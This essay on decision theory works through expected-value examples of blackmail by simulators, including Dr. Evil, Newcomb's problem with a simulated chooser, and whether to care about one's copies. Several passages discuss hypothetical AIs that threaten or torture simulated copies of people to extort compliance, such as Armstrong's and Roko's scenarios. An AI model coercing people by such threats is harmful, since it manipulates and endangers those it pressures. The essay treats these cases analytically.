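Suppose an observer has a credence of 0.9 that it is in a simulation, and faces a demand. If it refuses and is simulated, it loses 10. If it complies and is real, it loses 20. Otherwise it loses nothing. The expected value of complying is 0.1 × (−20) = −2, and that of refusing is 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so it should comply. With a credence of *c*, complying is better when 10*c* > 20(1 − *c*), so *c* must be above two thirds. An observer with a credence of 0.6 should therefore refuse, even though it thinks it is probably simulated.

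These figures treat the credence as fixed, but it may depend on the observer's policy. A committed simulator wants compliance and gains nothing by simulating someone it knows will refuse. If it never simulates such observers, one with a known policy of refusing has no copies and can be certain that it is real. It loses nothing by refusing, so its policy is worth 0, compared with −2 for complying.

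A simulator with a terminal goal might instead take 5 from everyone it simulates, whatever they do. Complying is then worth −4.5 − 2 = −6.5 and refusing is worth −4.5. The observer has good reason to fear being in this simulation, but complying doesn't help because it loses the 5 either way. If the terminal goal is to punish refusal, and the simulator ignores people's policies when it decides whom to simulate, being known to refuse doesn't protect the observer, and complying is again the better choice.

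| Why the simulator runs the simulation | What it does to those inside | Complying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment; it simulates people whatever their policy | Takes 10 from those who refuse | −2 | −9 |
| Commitment; it never simulates known refusers | Takes 10 from those who refuse | −2 | 0 |
| Terminal goal | Takes 5 from everyone | −6.5 | −4.5 |
| Terminal goal; it ignores people's policies | Takes 10 from those who refuse | −2 | −9 |
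| To gain information | Nothing | −2 | 0 |

An observer will rarely know which of these simulators it faces. Suppose it thinks that, if it is simulated, the simulator will punish refusal regardless of policy with probability *t*, and that otherwise its choice makes no difference. Complying is better when 0.9 × *t* × 10 > 2, so *t* must exceed about 22 per cent. If some simulators would punish compliance just as severely, the difference between the two probabilities must exceed about 22 percentage points. The cancellation argument therefore holds even when the opposing possibilities don't balance exactly, provided that the imbalance is moderate and complying would be a real sacrifice.

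A policy of refusal protects an observer only if the simulator knows about it. Suppose there is a probability *m* that the simulator mistakes a refuser for someone who will comply, and then makes nine copies. Each copy refuses and loses 10, so the expected loss is 90*m*. Under a policy of complying, only the original loses anything, and it loses 20. An observer that cares equally about itself and all its copies should therefore adopt a policy of refusal if *m* is below 2/9, which is again about 22 per cent.

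### Harm that began as blackmail

In 2010, the researcher Stuart Armstrong published a post about an AI that threatens simulated copies of people. Yudkowsky commented that he thought the right response was obvious, though he wasn't sure how to derive it from any decision theory. His rule was to ignore threats but respond to offers that would benefit both sides, and the thread *I ignore all threats of blackmail* is named after it.

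A commenter replied that the difference seems to depend on motive. In the commenter's example, described earlier, an AI offers to stop torturing people, and one should refuse the offer if the torture began as blackmail but accept it if the AI enjoys the torture.

In the worked example, a simulator takes 5 from everyone it simulates but offers to spare those who comply. Refusing is worth −4.5 and complying is worth −2. The observer's best response depends on why the simulator takes the 5, but the two possible cases look the same by the time the offer arrives. If the simulator would have taken the 5 anyway, the offer is an improvement and the observer should accept. If it takes the 5 only to extract compliance, and would have left known refusers alone, a policy of refusing is worth 0 and the observer should refuse.

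Another commenter agreed, but pointed out that this makes the answer depend on the arbitrarily distant past. The AI might have decided a billion years ago to enjoy something so that it would have better material for blackmail. The observer therefore needs to know both whether the AI enjoys torture now and whether it would have come to enjoy it if it had expected everyone to refuse.

That standard is demanding, and it is doubtful that an observer should always apply it. An agent choosing its tastes a billion years ago could hardly have known about one particular observer. At most, it could have predicted how observers generally respond. Refusing now loses this observer an extra 2.5 on average, and it makes such tastes less attractive to acquire only if this observer's decision is linked to those of many other observers.

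Either side can also be mistaken. The first commenter noted that an AI might wrongly believe that someone will give in to blackmail, or might think a refusal is just uncertain enough to make blackmail worth trying. The other party might mistake an AI that enjoys torture for a blackmailer and reject an offer that would have helped them both. The commenter worried that the two sides could get stuck in a bad outcome, and wondered whether an updateless agent should have a 1 in 10,000 chance of following a more conventional theory.

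Such an agent could accept doubtful offers much more often if, as in the earlier example, blackmail is worthwhile only against people who give in more than one time in ten. It could then accept 9 per cent of these offers without making blackmail worthwhile. It would still miss 91 per cent of the good deals, and the method works only if potential blackmailers know roughly how often it accepts.

The reply to the worry about mistakes was that the victim could ignore the blackmailer or retaliate out of spite. Someone favored adding altruistic punishment, harming a wrongdoer for the benefit of others despite a loss to oneself. This might help a target in the same world as the blackmailer, but a simulated observer usually has no way to harm its simulator, so it can only refuse.

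It is also hard to say exactly what makes something a threat. An employer's offer of a bonus for working at the weekend could equally be described as a threat to withhold the bonus from anyone who stays at home. Telling the two apart requires a default outcome for comparison. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* tentatively suggests defining the default as how agents would spend the resources they control if they spent less for instrumental reasons. On this definition, a simulator that hurts people for pleasure is acting by default, so its offer to stop is a trade, while one that hurts them to gain leverage has departed from the default and is making a threat. The definition fits the verdicts in the 2010 exchange, but applying it still requires knowing the simulator's motive.

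*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that an agent that makes a threat rules out later trade with its victim and may discourage others from cooperating with it, because the threat shows that it is very uncooperative. An agent with neighbours therefore has a reason to avoid blackmail that an isolated simulator lacks. If an isolated simulator offers to stop hurting people, an observer should be quicker to suspect that it began hurting them in order to make the offer.

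### Which simulators give usable guidance

The advice to refuse blackmail assumes that an observer can tell what a committed simulator wants from it. Arguably it can't, because agents make commitments to serve their own goals, and someone inside a simulation can see neither the commitment nor the goal. The possibility of a precommitted simulator might then matter to the observer without showing it what to do. Simulators whose goals promote their own creation would be more informative, because such goals should be more common than their opposites and an observer can work out roughly what they reward.

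This is right about bystanders but mostly wrong about targets. A commitment that its target can't discover won't change what the target does, so a competent simulator has no reason to make it. Nelson wanted people to make their promise in public, and Matolcsi sets out in detail what an AI would have to do to earn its planets. Someone who has thought hard about possible simulators and still has no idea what they want is therefore probably not a target, and can reasonably carry on as before. If a simulator might be making any one of ten incompatible demands, all equally likely, each has a probability of 10 per cent, well below the 22 per cent needed to make complying worthwhile in the example.

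An observer can also adopt a policy of ignoring threats, including those whose demands it has never heard of, and this policy discourages committed simulators from making them. But the observer can't earn a promised reward without knowing what the reward is for.

Self-promoting goals give weaker guidance than they first appear to, even apart from the difficulty of knowing what else those goals contain. A person's reason to help build the simulator depends largely on whether it rewards results or effort. If it rewards results by taking 10 from everyone in a civilisation that fails to build it, and one person's work raises the chance of success by one in a million, then working on the project improves that person's prospects by 0.9 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000, or nine millionths. In the example, the work also loses them 2 on average, so hardly anyone would have a reason to help.

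If the simulator rewards effort instead, each person has a much stronger incentive. But people could then earn the reward by working on projects they expect to fail, which would do little to make the simulator's goal more common. A simulator whose goal was to reward only well-directed effort might avoid both problems, but it would have to examine people's intentions closely.

This argument usually leads to the modest practical recommendation that people build an AI that honestly serves human values and leave it to work out what simulators are likely to reward. Most people would want that kind of AI even if they had never thought about simulators, so the argument gives them another reason to build it.

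### Whether Dr. Evil should surrender

Elga notes that what Dr. Evil ought to do depends on what he should believe and on how his beliefs and values should guide his actions. Nearly all of the paper is about belief. Given what he should believe, little more argument is needed to show that he should surrender, because his plans for the Earth aren't worth the risk of torture.

How bad the torture has to be for Dr. Evil to surrender depends on how he reasons. Suppose that the destruction of the Earth is worth *E* to him, whether or not he causes it, and that torture is worth −*T*. His credence in being the duplicate is one half. If he reasons causally, refusing has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the Earth, because it does so only if he is the real Dr. Evil, and a 50 per cent chance of getting him tortured. He should therefore surrender if *T* is greater than *E*.

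If Dr. Evil reasons evidentially and is confident that he and his double will do the same thing, his refusal is evidence that the real Dr. Evil is refusing too, so he expects the Earth to be destroyed whichever of the two he is. Refusing is worth *E* − *T*/2 and surrendering is worth 0, so he should surrender only if *T* is greater than 2*E*, twice the threshold for a causal reasoner.

In the worked example, this difference can reverse the answer. Suppose the observer cares about what the original loses, even if the observer is a copy. A causal reasoner should still comply, because a copy's choice has no effect on the original. An evidential reasoner expects the original to choose as it does, so it expects a loss of 20 if it complies and 9 if it refuses, and should refuse. If it also cares about all nine copies, refusing brings a total loss of 90, so it should comply.

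Policy-based reasoning can recommend refusal even to someone who cares only about avoiding punishment. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* describes a blackmailer called Omega, an almost perfect predictor who knows something embarrassing about you and will publish it unless you pay $100. Omega loses a little by making the threat and does so only because he has predicted that you will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory recommends refusing. Part of its original appeal was that agents who refuse seem to do better, since they don't receive such threats.

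The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who criticises this theory, describes the standard view that it is sometimes better to be irrational. In one example, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion and is considering blackmailing him. If he refused and exposed her, his own secret would come out too. A man known to be willing to do this would be a poor target. On the standard view, it is therefore useful to be such a man, but that doesn't make it rational to refuse once the threat has been made.

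The duplicate already exists when Dr. Evil reads the message, so he can't prevent its creation by refusing. A policy-based reasoner would ask whether the Force would have created the duplicate if it had expected him to refuse. If not, he should have a policy of refusing and keep to it now. If the Force would have created it anyway, he should surrender, provided the torture is bad enough. Elga doesn't specify which is true, so his principle about belief doesn't by itself establish that Dr. Evil should surrender. The Force's threat is far more credible than that of Roko's AI, because the Force can copy Dr. Evil exactly and he knows that it never lies.

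A causal reasoner also has to consider what the simulator predicted, because this affects how many copies there are. Suppose the simulator made nine copies if it expected the observer to comply and none otherwise, and the observer thinks the probability that it expected compliance is *x*. The observer should comply only if its credence in being simulated is above two thirds. Under the self-sampling assumption, that credence is 0.9*x*, so *x* must exceed 74 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption, it is 9*x*/(9*x* + 1), so *x* must exceed only 22 per cent. An observer who has always been stubborn will probably put *x* low and refuse, while one who has usually given in will put it high and comply. Both may therefore behave as the simulator predicted, even though neither was trying to follow a policy.

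### Newcomb's problem with a simulated chooser

The best-known test of causal and evidential reasoning is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box beside it holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes by the time you choose. An evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million, while a causal reasoner takes both, because the choice can't change what is inside.

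In August 2026, the statistician Radford Neal argued in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the answer depends on how the predictor works. He says a predictor could be fairly accurate by using statistics about how different groups of people choose. In one example, a town's inhabitants are of either Norwegian or Italian descent, and a predictor who knows what they eat or how well they bowl is right 80 per cent of the time. Neal thinks you should take both boxes in this case. But to be right 99.99 per cent of the time, the predictor would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail. Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it wasn't the original.

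The chooser then has a credence of one half in being the simulation. If it is real, taking one box loses it $1,000. If it is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1 million in the real box. For a chooser that cares about the original, taking one box is better on average by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

The result of this causal calculation doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. The evidential advantage is $999,000 multiplied by that accuracy, because the chooser also treats its decision as evidence of what its counterpart does. Both calculations favor taking one box. For a near-perfect predictor, the evidential figure is about twice as large because, as Neal explains, the causal figure includes the benefit from only one of the two choosers.

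Causal and evidential reasoning no longer agree if the simulated chooser doesn't care about the original. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after either choice, so a selfish chooser has nothing at stake unless it is real. It should therefore decide as if it is real, in which case causal reasoning recommends taking both boxes, while evidential reasoning still recommends taking one.

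The simulated chooser's decision therefore does not affect its own treatment but determines what happens to someone else. By contrast, the choice Dr. Evil's duplicate makes determines whether the Force tortures it but has no effect on the Earth. A simulator can influence an unselfish observer without rewarding or punishing anyone inside the simulation, as long as the simulator acts on the result outside.

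Neal considers indifference to the original bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. He argues that because people change from minute to minute, someone who cared only about "me", and not about others who closely resemble them, would have no reason to care about their own future. But a selfish person can care about their future self because that person will remember their present life and carry on their plans. The original doesn't remember being in the simulation and isn't a later stage of the simulated chooser. Concern for one's original may be natural, but a selfish chooser can be consistent without it.

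The result also depends on whether the simulation is conscious. If it isn't, a conscious chooser knows that they are not the simulation, and Neal would treat the prediction like one based on statistics.

The original and its copies don't always do best by behaving identically. Neal imagines a predictor who runs three simulations, each of which can make its own random choice, and goes by the majority. If every chooser takes one box with probability *p*, the majority does so with probability *q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The original's expected payoff is

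$1,000,000*q* + $1,000(1 − *p*).

This is highest when *p* is about 0.99983, where it exceeds $1 million by eight cents. The gain is trivial, but it shows that treating the original and its copies as a single person who must always make the same choice can lead to a slightly worse policy.

Similar reasoning applies to Omega's blackmail. If Omega predicts people by simulating them, someone who receives the threat may be in the simulation that Omega runs to decide whether to make it. By refusing, a simulated person can spare the original from ever receiving the threat. Suppose publication would be as bad as losing $300, and the person thinks it equally likely that they are real or simulated. (Half is if anything too high a credence in being real, because real people receive the threat only if their simulation gave in.)

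If the person is real, refusing instead of paying loses them an extra $200. If they are simulated, refusing saves the original $100 if the original would have paid, and $300 if the original would have refused. A causal reasoner who cares about the original should therefore refuse, as functional decision theory recommends, but only if it thinks the original is more likely to refuse than to pay. An evidential reasoner doesn't need this expectation, because refusing is itself strong evidence of being in the simulation.

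### Disregarding one's copies

In the comments on *Our Reality*, Vladimir Nesov argues that people may be right not to care what happens to their simulated instances. He says an exact simulation of your behaviour can be as irrelevant to your decisions as a stranger thinking about you, or someone writing down a huge number that happens to encode your mind. Even if most instances of you are simulated, that doesn't mean you should regard their surroundings as your reality. Nesov treats the physical world as his reality because he currently thinks it is what he should care about.

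Nesov also rejects the question of how likely you are to be one instance or another. If a world contains several instances of your mind, they all make the same decision and jointly affect that world. He would instead ask how probable the world is and how your decision would affect it, counting the world only once. In the worked example, the observer then no longer needs the credence of 0.9, but it must decide how much weight, *w*, to give each copy relative to the original. Complying loses the original 20, and refusing loses the nine copies a weighted total of 90*w*, so refusing is better if *w* is below 2/9. An observer with Nesov's values sets *w* to zero and refuses however many copies the simulator makes.

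Other commenters objected that the simulator's plans could matter a great deal to someone who might be simulated. One said he would care if his instance suddenly stopped existing. Another thought even a plausible guess about what would end the simulation could change how people should behave tomorrow. A commenter closer to Nesov's position replied that a simulation run to predict real events is most useful if it has the same physics as the real world, in which case people should act much the same way in either.

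Elga imagines Dr. Evil trying a simpler form of indifference by saying, before the message arrives, that he doesn't care what happens to any duplicates. This doesn't help him once it arrives, because he can no longer be sure that he isn't one of them. Nesov's version avoids the problem by requiring the duplicate not to care about its own treatment either. If the Force knew that both would think this way, it would have no reason to make the threat.

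An AI that cares only about real paperclips could easily meet this requirement, but most people couldn't, because a copy in agony would have to regard its own pain as irrelevant. A simulator that understood people well would expect many who accept Nesov's argument to give in when they faced torture themselves, so it could still threaten them.
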